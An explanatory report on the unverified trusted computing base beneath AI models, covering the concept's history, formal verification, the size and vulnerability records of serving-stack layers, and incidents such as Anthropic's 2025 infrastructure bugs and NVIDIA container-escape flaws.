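# The unverified trusted computing base of modern AI software stacks

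## What a trusted computing base is and what runs beneath an AI model

A computer system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated property of the system. The term comes from military computer security research of the 1970s, and engineers now apply it to phones, cloud servers and much else. It matters for AI because a trained model is only a file of numbers, called weights, and answering a question takes a long chain of other software to load those numbers onto a graphics processor (GPU), feed in the question and return the result to the user. Almost none of that software comes with a proof that it works correctly.

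AI companies make promises that depend on this chain, and most of them concern three properties. Secrecy means that the weights and users' data do not leak. Integrity means that the output is what the named model computes, not the output of a cheaper model or a faulty calculation. Containment means that a program the model runs, such as a script it wrote to analyse a spreadsheet, stays in its sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network.

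### Origins of the term

In October 1972 the consultancy James P. Anderson & Co. completed a planning study for the US Air Force on computers that hold information at several levels of classification. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data against a list of what is permitted. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

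*Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) built on the reference monitor and defined the base as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Nibaldi wrote the report at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US government, a month after drafting a scheme for grading secure systems in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (1979). She advised designers to leave out of the base every operation that has no bearing on security, and to have the hardware do as much of the protecting as it can. Designers then have much less to prove, because the base contains every mechanism that matters for security, and a proof that it enforces the policy therefore holds for the whole system.

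*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses a printer queue to explain why the trusted computing base tends to grow in practice. The military security rule forbids a program with a high classification from altering files with a lower one, because it might leak secrets into them. The program that manages the queue must run at the highest level to read every file, but it must also delete each file after printing, which the rule forbids. Designers therefore exempt the program from the rule. A security proof must then cover the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system) and all the exempted programs together.

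Later writers most often quote the definition in the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. It defines the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. (Firmware is software that runs on a device or on the mainboard, below the operating system.) The standard also gives a test for where the base ends: "system elements excluded from it need not be trusted to maintain protection".

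Two less famous passages in the Department of Defense's standard apply well to AI servers. The department chose the term partly to cover systems that fail Anderson's requirement of smallness, and it accepted that the base might be the entire system. When designers add protection to an existing system, the base spreads over most of it, and testing, which is never exhaustive, becomes the main evidence that the protection works. Correct enforcement under the standard also depends on the settings that administrators enter, such as a user's clearance, so even a flawless base fails if those settings are wrong.

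### The base changes with the promise

Since the definition ties the base to a policy, the same machine has a different base for each policy. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a design to stop one user's data from reaching another user on a shared server for language models. A serving engine on such a server batches the users' requests and runs the model on them. The design encrypts each user's data before the serving engine receives it, and leaves decryption to a small monitor that alone controls the GPUs.

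If the promise is that no user's data reaches another user, the trusted computing base includes the monitor, the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The serving engine is outside the base, and Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker may control it completely.

A stronger promise is that the company running the server cannot read the data either. The host's operating system and hypervisor must then leave the trusted computing base, because that company controls them. Hardware that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and a cut-down Linux inside the encrypted region take their place. NVIDIA's driver and its CUDA runtime (the mostly closed software through which programs launch work on its GPUs) stay in the base.

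The trusted computing base changes again if the system must also guarantee correct answers. Shi and colleagues don't guarantee this, because they assume users can detect output that is clearly degraded or wrong. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish but much less so for a subtle change, such as a truncated prompt. Encryption doesn't stop a faulty serving engine from submitting the wrong work to the GPU, so guaranteeing integrity puts the engine back in the base.

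### Trusted, trustworthy and verified

A component is trusted if the system relies on it, trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, and verified if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a written specification. NVIDIA's driver is therefore trusted on nearly every server that uses NVIDIA's GPUs, whatever its quality. Long testing and careful review can make a component trustworthy without proof, and a verified component can still be a poor choice if its specification omits what the user cares about.

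"Verified" also covers claims of very different strength, and Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the term is overloaded. The claims range from an automatic analysis showing that a program never divides by zero to a proof that everything the program can do agrees with its specification. Andronick works on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with proofs of the strong kind.

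Two of these claims recur in work on systems software. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Functional correctness, the stronger claim, means that the program computes exactly what its specification says. The seL4 developers point out that functional correctness rules out buffer overflows and memory leaks.

### What a proof about software consists of

A proof about software consists of a specification, a program, a set of assumptions and a proof checker. For example, suppose an engineer wants to prove that two requests to a language model never own the same block of GPU memory. While the model answers, this memory holds each request's intermediate results, called the KV cache, in fixed-size blocks. The serving engine keeps a table of which request owns which block.

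The specification is a precise statement of that wish. For any two different requests r and s, at every moment,

blocks(r) ∩ blocks(s) = ∅.

The program has two functions, one that assigns a free block to a request and one that takes blocks back. The proof is by induction. At the start no request owns anything, so the statement holds. The engineer must then show that if it holds before either function runs, it also holds afterwards. The statement alone is too weak for this step, because the assigning function might pick a "free" block that another request already owns. The engineer must therefore prove a stronger statement, which adds that the list of free blocks has no duplicates and never contains an owned block. Finding such stronger statements is much of the work in real proofs.

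Writing the specification can be just as hard. Many serving engines deliberately let requests with the same opening text share blocks to save computation. The formula above is false for those engines even when they work correctly, so the engineer would have to state exactly when sharing is allowed.

The proof also depends on assumptions, including that the Python interpreter executes the two functions faithfully, that GPU kernels (functions that run on the graphics processor) read only the blocks on their list, and that no other code changes the functions or the table. Shi and colleagues showed what happens when the last assumption fails. They used a known vulnerability in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, to run their own code inside the engine. That code replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two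 simulated users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings at the same time, both received a reply addressed to Alice. A proof about the original function would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented this.

For larger programs the usual statement is that every behaviour of the program is one that the specification allows:

assumptions ⇒ behaviours(program) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

Nibaldi described a chain of three such statements. The first is that a detailed specification upholds a mathematical model of the policy, the second that the source code matches the specification, and the third that the machine code matches the source. If all three hold, a policy rule that applies to each run separately also holds for the machine code. Secrecy needs an extra argument because it involves comparing runs. An outsider must observe the same thing whatever the secret is.

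The proofs of the seL4 kernel depend on fewer assumptions than they did at first, but some remain. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A later tool checks the compiled program, which removes the need to trust the compiler or the linker on the processors it supports, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. According to the same page, the proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing. The remaining assumptions concern boot code, hardware and direct memory access, by which a device reads and writes main memory without involving the processor. The assumption about direct memory access is substantial on an AI server, because GPUs constantly move data this way.

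The fourth part is the proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. seL4's proofs use Isabelle/HOL, a proof tool whose designers kept the code that users must trust to a minimum. Lean, another proof tool, follows the same principle. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof must trust the checker, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, and anyone who runs a compiled Lean program must also trust the compiler.

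A malicious author could still try to alter what the theorem means instead of proving it. For high-risk cases, among which it includes proofs from unaligned AI, Lean's manual recommends that a person first write the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Lean's comparator tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and replays it outside the sandbox with Lean's own checker, an independent checker, or both. With a proof, users therefore need to trust a specification, a list of assumptions and a small checker instead of a large program.

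### From a user's question to the chip and back

When a user sends a question from a chat application, the application encrypts it, so an eavesdropper on the connection learns only addresses, sizes and times. A gateway at the edge of the provider's network decrypts the question, checks the user's account and forwards the question. The gateway is an ordinary program with no special rights over the machine, but it handles every question and answer unencrypted.

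Before a user's question reaches the model, orchestration software, often Kubernetes, has decided which machine runs which program. Its agent on each machine has administrator rights and starts programs in containers. A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of files, network and other processes, and it shares the operating-system kernel with everything else on the machine. The orchestration software doesn't need to read the questions, but it holds passwords and keys, and whoever controls it can start any program on the same machine as the model.

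The serving engine runs inside a container with the privileges of a normal user program. It splits text into tokens (numbered fragments of words), groups requests into batches, manages the KV cache and launches GPU kernels. Shi and colleagues describe the CPU as doing the scheduling and the GPU as computing on user data. Their encryption depends on this division, but they still had to move the splitting of text into tokens to the user's device. In an ordinary deployment, the engine handles unencrypted questions and answers and has access to the model's weights.

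Much of the engine is Python code, which the Python interpreter executes. Every package that the engine imports runs in the same process with the same rights, so a package for reading images can also access the conversations. Shi and colleagues counted 244 dynamic libraries that vLLM imports. The framework, usually PyTorch, is one of the imported packages. It holds the weights, reserves GPU memory and translates the model into a sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, with a GPU kernel for each.

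Many of those GPU kernels come from the CUDA libraries, and the CUDA runtime turns each kernel launch into commands for the device. This software also runs inside the engine's process and handles unencrypted data, but outsiders can inspect little of it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces six paths that data takes between the processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, which encrypts that traffic. It lists the protection on the path that CUDA programs use as unknown, because the runtime and the part of the driver that runs beside it are closed source.

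Privileged code begins below CUDA with the driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU. Part of NVIDIA's driver runs inside the operating-system kernel with the kernel's full rights, and NVIDIA publishes the source of that part. This part manages the GPU's memory and delivers firmware to the GPU. The kernel itself controls memory, files and network connections, and can read the memory of every process. On a rented cloud machine, a hypervisor runs beneath the kernel and can read the memory of every virtual machine unless the processor encrypts it.

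The GPU's firmware runs on small processors within the GPU. In the H100 start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, one of these processors checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that the driver delivers, and another runs the firmware to initialise the GPU and manage its resources. The signature confirms who made the firmware but not whether it is correct. The interface between the driver and the firmware is also large, with 1,588 types of command that the researchers could decode. The GPU needs unencrypted code and data to work on, and when the confidential mode is off, the host's administrators can read and change GPU memory directly.

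Mainboard firmware starts the server before the operating system loads. On Intel and AMD machines, part of it stays active afterwards in System Management Mode, with more privilege than the operating-system kernel. The mainboard also carries a separate small computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely. Gu and colleagues list it as one of the routes an attacker could use to reach the GPU's settings. The chips, at the bottom of the stack, execute every instruction and hold the data unencrypted while they do so.

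These steps produce a score for each possible next token. The engine picks a token, repeats the process until the answer is complete, and sends the text back through the gateway. If the answer includes a program to run, another service passes that program to a sandbox, often a container on a different machine.

### What training and building add

Training uses most of the same layers and adds some others. Thousands of GPUs combine their results after every step, and a communication library moves the data directly between their memories, often without going through the operating-system kernel. An error in this exchange changes the weights without stopping the run. Large models also need this library to generate answers, because their weights do not fit on one GPU.

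The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a set of files with all the weights, so anyone who can read the storage has the model. Some checkpoint formats can also contain Python code that runs when a program loads the file. Data loading is another risk because its worker processes decode untrusted text, images and archives from the internet with the training job's permissions. Poisoned training data is outside integrity in the sense used here, because a server can faithfully compute a model's output even if bad training data may have made the model harmful.

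Compilers turn source code into the machine code that chips execute. PyTorch can compile new GPU kernels while a model is in service, so the compiler may be present on the production machine. Package servers deliver the Python packages and container images that machines install. Compilers and package servers do not normally handle a user's question, but a fault in either can end up in every layer that does.

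### Which layers are critical for which property

A layer is critical for a property if a single fault in it can break that property. The marks in the table assume an ordinary server with confidential computing switched off. The model's programs run in a container on a separate machine without a GPU, and that machine's operating system limits their access to files and the network. Containment means that a program reaches only what the sandbox permits. Text that the program is allowed to send back could still attack the software that reads it, which would be a failure of that software's secrecy or integrity. For data loading and communication between GPUs during training, integrity means that the weights are what the stated training run computes.

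Nearly every layer is critical for both secrecy and integrity. Containment depends on far fewer layers, none of them specific to AI. However, giving a sandbox access to a GPU is enough to add the GPU's driver and firmware to the trusted computing base for containment. If a sandbox runs in its own virtual machine, containment depends on the hypervisor instead of the operating-system kernel inside the virtual machine.

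| Layer | Secrecy | Integrity | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | Not critical: they carry encrypted traffic, though sizes and times remain visible | Not critical: the encryption exposes any change | Not critical: the sandbox's host blocks forbidden traffic before it leaves |
| Gateway | Critical: it handles questions and answers in the clear | Critical: it can alter both, or forward a question to the wrong model | Not critical: it has no part in the sandbox |
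| Orchestration and container tools | Critical: they hold keys and can start programs beside the model | Critical: they select the model and version that run | Critical: they set the sandbox's limits |
| Serving engine | Critical: it can mix users' data; not critical if it handles only encrypted data | Critical: it controls what the GPU computes and for whom | Not critical: it runs on a different machine |
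| Python interpreter and packages | Critical: they share the engine's memory and rights | Critical: they can change any step of the engine | Not critical: an interpreter in the sandbox is inside the wall |
| Framework | Critical: it has access to weights and user data | Critical: it selects the operations | Not critical: it forms no part of the wall |
| CUDA runtime and libraries | Critical: they work on data in the clear | Critical: they supply and launch the GPU kernels | Not critical: the sandbox has no GPU |
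| GPU driver | Critical: it manages GPU memory with full privilege | Critical: it can corrupt memory or commands | Not critical here; critical if the sandbox has a GPU |
| Operating-system kernel and hypervisor | Critical: they can read all memory; confidential computing can remove those of the host | Critical: they can change all memory | Critical: they are the sandbox's wall |
| GPU firmware | Critical: it controls access to GPU memory | Critical: it controls how the GPU runs | Not critical here; critical if the sandbox has a GPU |
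| Mainboard firmware | Critical: part of it outranks the operating-system kernel | Critical: for the same reason | Critical: it can undo the kernel's protection |
| Chips | Critical: they hold data in the clear | Critical: they do the arithmetic | Critical for the processor, which enforces memory protection; not for the GPU |
| Communication between GPUs | Critical: it moves model data and user data | Critical: a wrong sum changes weights or answers | Not critical: the sandbox does not use it |
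| Checkpoints and their storage | Critical: the files contain the weights | Critical: an altered file is a different model, unless the loader checks a known fingerprint | Not critical: the sandbox has no access to them |
| Data loading | Critical: a hostile file can take over a process beside the weights | Critical: lost or altered examples change the weights | Not critical: it runs elsewhere |
| Compilers | Critical: they can put a fault into any layer that handles data | Critical: they can change what any program computes | Critical: they build the kernel and the sandbox tools |
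| Package servers | Critical: they can deliver altered software, unless the installer checks a known fingerprint | Critical: for the same reason | Critical: they supply the sandbox host as well |

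## Measurements of the layers' size, rate of change and recorded vulnerabilities

A proof usually gets longer as the program grows, and any change to the program can invalidate the proof. The size of a critical layer and its rate of change therefore give a first idea of whether anyone could verify it. Vulnerability records add evidence about faults already found. Most of these figures are public, but each depends heavily on what the person counting chose to include.

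### Lines of code

Shi and colleagues counted the lines of code in six open-source components of AI systems and looked up their CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities). The components were vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers (a library of ready-made models), ONNX (a format for moving models between frameworks), TensorFlow (Google's counterpart to PyTorch) and Triton Inference Server (NVIDIA's program for serving models). The last column of the table shows the number of CVEs divided by the number of lines of code.

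| Component | Lines of code | CVEs | CVEs per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 146,000 | 31 | 212 |
| PyTorch | 2.4 million | 18 | 7.5 |
| Transformers | 615,000 | 4 | 6.5 |
| ONNX | 128,000 | 4 | 31 |
| TensorFlow | 1.9 million | 439 | 231 |
| Triton Inference Server | 78,000 | 7 | 90 |

vLLM is small because other packages do much of its work. Shi and colleagues put vLLM and its dependencies together at 3.6 million lines. vLLM, PyTorch and Transformers make up about 3.2 million of these, which leaves less than half a million for everything else. That looks low for a program that imports 244 dynamic libraries (files of compiled code that a program loads when it runs). The figure presumably excludes the libraries whose source NVIDIA keeps closed.

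Shi and colleagues report 1.4 million lines of code for the CUDA driver, which probably covers only the part whose source NVIDIA publishes. They list the size of the CUDA runtime as unknown, and outsiders cannot count the lines in the GPU's closed firmware either.

The Linux kernel is much larger than all of these together. The first test version of Linux 7.3, from August 2026, has 40.98 million lines, according to *Linux 7.3-rc1代码逼近4100万行！AMDGPU驱动独占16%、超650万行* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About 30.9 million lines are code, and the rest are comments and blank lines.

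This total depends on the counting program. The blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four programs on the same copy of Linux 7.2 and got totals from 40.4 million to 43.2 million. The lowest came from cloc, the most commonly used, which by default skips about 2.1 million lines of files that describe the hardware of particular devices. The highest came from counting every line of every file. Wallen, in *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, attributed the 43 million to cloc, but sk's test contradicts this. Cloc also counts about 541,000 lines of documentation and 554,000 lines of data as code. These differences are too small to affect any argument about verification, so 40 million is a reasonable round figure.

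Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that Linux had 20 million lines in mid-2015 and that drivers now make up more than half of its code. Linux keeps growing even though its developers delete old code. They removed more than 140,000 lines in version 7.1, but sk measured a net gain of about 563,000 lines between that version and the first test version of 7.2.

### How fast the code changes

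vLLM received 7,500 commits in a year, according to Shi and colleagues. (A commit is one recorded set of changes.) That is one commit about every 70 minutes, day and night, or one a year for every 19 lines in the program. SGLang, a rival serving engine, received 5,000.

Linux 7.3 set records with 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Eight months earlier, version 6.19 had set the previous known record for number of developers, with 2,141 contributing 14,344 commits (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*).

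Linux changes more slowly than vLLM relative to its size. A new version of Linux appears about every two months, so if each had as many commits as version 7.3, there would be roughly 110,000 commits a year, or one for every 360 lines of code. vLLM gets nearly 20 times as many commits per line. The comparison is rough because a commit can alter one line or thousands.

These rates matter because a proof covers one version of a program. Suppose an engineer has proved that vLLM never assigns the same block of GPU memory to two requests. After every commit that changes the block table, or any code the proof makes assumptions about, the engineer must rerun the proof and perhaps repair it. A commit to an unrelated feature might require no work. The work needed to keep a proof up to date therefore depends on the number of commits and on how cleanly the program separates the proved part from the rest.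 In vLLM the separation is poor, as the attack on its block table showed.

### A sum for one server

Consider a server that runs Linux, NVIDIA's driver, PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM. In millions of lines, with Linux rounded to 40, the total is

40 + 1.4 + 2.4 + 0.615 + 0.146 ≈ 44.6.

Linux accounts for 90% of this. Engineers can build a much smaller Linux kernel by leaving out drivers and management interfaces that the machine does not need, and Shi and colleagues use one of about 1 million lines. The total is then

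1 + 1.4 + 2.4 + 0.615 + 0.146 ≈ 5.6.

The verified microkernel seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code. The server with ordinary Linux has about 4,460 times as much, and the server with the small kernel has about 560 times as much.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Linux because a microkernel leaves file systems, networking and most drivers to separate programs, which a complete server built on seL4 would also need. The ratios therefore show how much larger an AI server's software is than one well-known verified program, without establishing how small an equivalent server could be.

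Cutting Linux to a fortieth of its size shrinks the whole stack only to an eighth of its size, because PyTorch and the driver make up more than two-thirds of what remains. Shi and colleagues' design removes the serving engine, PyTorch and Transformers from the trusted computing base for secrecy. The remaining components whose size is known still total 2.4 million lines, 240 times the size of seL4. The design's monitor accounts for 5,600 of those lines.

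All these totals are incomplete. The two server totals omit the CUDA runtime and libraries, the Python interpreter, most Python packages, Kubernetes and its container tools, any hypervisor, the compilers and all the firmware.

### What line counts miss

Most of the 40 million lines in Linux never run on an AI server, because they support hardware that the server does not have. The largest driver, for AMD's GPUs, has 6.52 million lines, which is 16% of the total and more than four times the size Shi and colleagues give for NVIDIA's driver. The AMD driver does nothing on a server with NVIDIA GPUs. As sk points out, much of this hardware support code sits in modules that the kernel loads only when it finds the matching hardware. An ordinary program can cause the kernel to load some other modules, for example by opening a rare type of network connection, which makes those modules easier to reach.

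A verifier would still have to show that the unused code stays unused. The simplest way is to build a kernel without it, which is one reason the 1-million-line kernel is a better guide to the verification problem than the full source.

Generated code also inflates the count. Much of AMD's driver consists of lists that name each hardware register and each field in it, and these lists contain almost no logic. AMD's code and these lists made up about a third of the changes in the first test version of Linux 7.3, according to 凤凰网. One of the programs that sk ran also estimated the number of branches, which are points where a program chooses between paths. There was one branch for about every 8 lines of code in C source files, but only one for about every 127 lines in C header files, where such lists normally go.

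A proof must cover every path through the code, so a line in a list of constants usually takes far less work to verify than a line that branches. But a wrong constant can send a command to the wrong register, and a proof about the driver's logic would not reveal the mistake unless the specification contained the correct number from an independent source.

The counts omit some generated code, such as the GPU kernels that PyTorch compiles while a model is in use. To verify these kernels, engineers would have to either prove in advance that the compiler always produces correct ones or check each kernel as it is generated.

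The measurements also leave out closed binaries. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* says NVIDIA's drivers take up gigabytes. Edera sells a product that isolates these drivers, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous. It also calls their kernel modules closed, although NVIDIA now publishes their source. The size in gigabytes can't be converted into a line count, because NVIDIA's libraries contain the same GPU kernels compiled for several GPU generations.

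The size of a layer's interface is a useful second measure, since a proof must cover every command that less trusted software can send. Edera counts hundreds of largely undocumented commands that a program in a container can send to NVIDIA's driver. The monitor in Shi and colleagues' design accepts 32 commands, whereas Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command between the driver and the firmware. Two programs with the same number of lines can therefore take very different amounts of work to verify, depending on the number and complexity of the commands they accept.

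Counts of source code do not cover configuration, such as the image tag that Kubernetes uses to fetch a container image. The owner of a tag can often move it to a newer image. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) warns that two machines can therefore run different code under the same tag. A machine that fetches the image a week later may receive a version that no security review covered, and a line count or proof of the earlier version may not apply to it.

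NVIDIA offers recipes that fix the version and settings of each component for a given combination of hardware, cloud and operating system. It now also offers a tool that records which AI programs run on a cluster. The tool recognises only certain types of program, so its record may be incomplete.

### Why CVE counts do not measure defects

Judging by CVEs per line, TensorFlow looks 31 times worse than PyTorch. It is hard to believe that it has 31 times as many faults per line, since both are large frameworks that do much the same job. A fault becomes a CVE only if somebody finds it, treats it as a security problem and publishes an entry. As a rough model,

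CVEs ≈ faults × share that people find × share of those that receive an entry.

The last two factors can easily differ between projects. If researchers had found five times as large a share of TensorFlow's faults as of the other framework's, and a known TensorFlow fault were six times as likely to receive an entry, this gap could appear even with almost the same number of faults per line in both frameworks. The CVE counts alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from each factor.

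CVE counts also depend on how a project divides its faults into entries. One of the TensorFlow advisories that Shi and colleagues cite concerns a data leak in a single operation, StringNGrams. Because a framework contains many operations, a project that publishes a separate entry for each one that mishandles malformed input will accumulate CVEs quickly. Another project might fix the same faults together as ordinary bugs.

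It is also not always clear which project a fault belongs to. All three exploits that Shi and colleagues list for PyTorch are in TorchServe and PyTorch Lightning, separate programs that developers built around it. One of the advisories they list for vLLM describes a fix that attackers could bypass if the server also had a version of PyTorch older than 2.6.0, so a vLLM user's exposure depended partly on PyTorch.

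Databases also introduce errors. The table above gives 7 CVEs for Triton Inference Server, but NVIDIA's bulletins had already listed 8 by February 2025, more than a year before Shi and colleagues' paper appeared. The stack.watch page *NVIDIA*, which draws on the US National Vulnerability Database, listed 65 in November 2026. Using that count raises Triton's rate from 90 to more than 800 CVEs per million lines, well above TensorFlow's.

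The count on the same page can also be far too low. The page lists one CVE under NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. NVIDIA listed seven in its own bulletins between September 2024 and February 2025 alone. According to the website, some vulnerabilities may appear under a different product name.

Stack.watch counted 34 CVEs across all NVIDIA products in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to late November. Part of this rise comes from undercounting in 2024, since NVIDIA's bulletins for that year name more than 60. The range of products also affects the totals. On one day in November 2026, 13 entries appeared for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running programs in sandboxes, and two weeks earlier 8 had appeared for the cluster scheduler Slurm. These 21 entries don't mean that any older NVIDIA product became less safe.

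A plain count also gives minor vulnerabilities the same weight as serious ones, such as the vLLM vulnerability that put Alice's name in Bob's reply. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA Cuda Toolkit*, the CUDA Toolkit, NVIDIA's package of CUDA software and developer tools, had 22 CVEs in 2025 with an average severity of 3.6 out of 10. Many of them let a malformed file crash a tool that a developer had started by hand.

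CVEs are better evidence about particular claims. Each normally records a real fault in a specific version, so a few are enough to refute a claim that a component has had no faults.

### The claim that CUDA has had no CVEs

Shi and colleagues defend leaving NVIDIA's software in their trusted computing base by describing CUDA as steady and relatively secure, with "no public CVEs reported in the past decade". They cite CVEdetails, a website that sorts CVEs by product.

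NVIDIA published 11 security bulletins for the CUDA Toolkit between October 2020 and February 2025, covering 32 CVEs. It has published more since, including one on November 3, 2026.

A narrower version of the claim might still be true. The entries that stack.watch describes for 2022 to early 2026 concern two tools for inspecting compiled GPU programs (cuobjdump and nvdisasm), the Nsight developer tools, and nvJPEG (a GPU image-processing library). None concerns the runtime library that launches GPU kernels. For example, stack.watch describes nine of the ten CVEs in NVIDIA's February 2025 bulletin, all in the two inspection tools, which a production server doesn't need to run. Faults in nvJPEG are more relevant, because a server that accepts images from users might use it to decode them.

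The claim fails much more clearly for the driver. NVIDIA's bulletins from January 2018 to March 2025 list more than 200 CVEs under "GPU Display Driver", which also serves data-centre GPUs despite its name. The bulletins cover both Windows and Linux, so not all of these CVEs would affect an AI server, but some recent ones could. In 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council drew attention to a Linux driver flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The driver could use memory after freeing it, which might let an attacker gain extra privileges and run code.

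The way databases label products may explain the mistake. For example, stack.watch lists NVIDIA's entries under names such as "Geforce", "Tesla", "Gpu Display Driver" and "Gpu Driver", none of which contains the word CUDA, so a search for a CUDA driver could easily find nothing.

For Shi and colleagues' design, the driver matters more than the inspection tools because the secrecy guarantee depends on it. The driver's record removes one of their reasons for trusting it without a proof, but doesn't show that the design is insecure, since their monitor limits the requests that reach the driver. The runtime's lack of known CVEs is weak evidence that it is sound, because its closed source makes faults harder to find. Outsiders also cannot check whether the runtime's code has changed as little as the paper says.

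## Failures in deployed systems, layer by layer

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a layer is critical, because a single fault there has broken secrecy, integrity or containment in a working system. Incident reports don't establish how often a layer fails, since companies report only the failures they notice and choose which of those to explain publicly. But a detailed report often shows how long a fault went unnoticed, and sometimes whether a proof would have prevented it.

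### Wrong answers from Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's explanation, places the faults outside the models themselves. All three broke integrity, because users received answers that their chosen model would not have given on a correctly working server.

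The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers greatly increased the misrouting. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix by September 18.

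On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, introduced another fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some programs contained syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and now tests for unexpected characters when it deploys new software.

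The remaining fault was in XLA, the compiler that translates models into instructions for TPUs. To choose Claude's next token, the software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then picks one of them at random. Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips, which makes sorting all the probabilities slow, so it used a faster operation called approximate top-k, which may make mistakes among the least probable tokens.

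This fault's history begins in December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different steps could work with slightly different values. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.3015, the nearest 16-bit value is about 0.3008. If one step records the maximum as 0.3015 and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit values reach that maximum, the top token is dropped.

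On August 26, 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround, believing that the new code had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse fault, in which approximate top-k returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave degraded answers until Anthropic restored the old code on September 4. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved on September 9, but three days later Anthropic added that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

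A verified compiler would probably have prevented the top-k fault if its specification had included the right condition. Let p(t) be the probability of token t, and S the set of tokens that the operation returns. The condition is that

if p(t) > p(u) for every other token u, then t ∈ S.

This still allows mistakes among unlikely tokens, so the operation could remain fast. The precision problem of December 2024 is harder to rule out, because XLA's default setting lets the compiler use more precision than the program specifies. Two steps could each satisfy a specification that allows this and still produce different most probable tokens.

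Anthropic's tests missed all this for weeks. Its benchmarks were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. InfoQ quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). Such tests would have been useful, but one that ran the operation alone, with a different batch size, could easily have passed despite the fault.

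Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, without waiting for a corrected compiler. It also began running quality tests continuously on the servers that handle users' requests.

A similar episode in 2026 involved software above all these layers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes how Anthropic traced two months of user complaints about Claude Code to three faults in the program that surrounds the model. In one case, Anthropic released a change on March 26 that was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The serving engine and everything below it could have worked correctly, because the fault was in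 the text they received. A proof of integrity that starts at the serving engine would not cover this kind of fault.

### Escapes from GPU containers

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, has repeatedly failed to isolate those containers from the host machine. The best-known flaw, CVE-2024-0132, let a malicious container image reach the host's files. An attacker could exploit it by changing something after the toolkit had checked that it was safe but before the toolkit used it. The flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and NVIDIA fixed it in September 2024.

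That fix was incomplete. TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* reports that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a way around it, which became CVE-2025-23359. The security company Trend Micro also examined the September update and warned in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* that patched systems could still be open to container escapes, so administrators who had installed the update promptly had reason to believe, wrongly, that they were safe.

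As with vLLM's block table, a proof about the toolkit could be valid and still miss the problem if it assumed files stay the same between the check and the use. A useful proof would have to allow for other programs changing the file system between any two steps, which makes it considerably harder to write.

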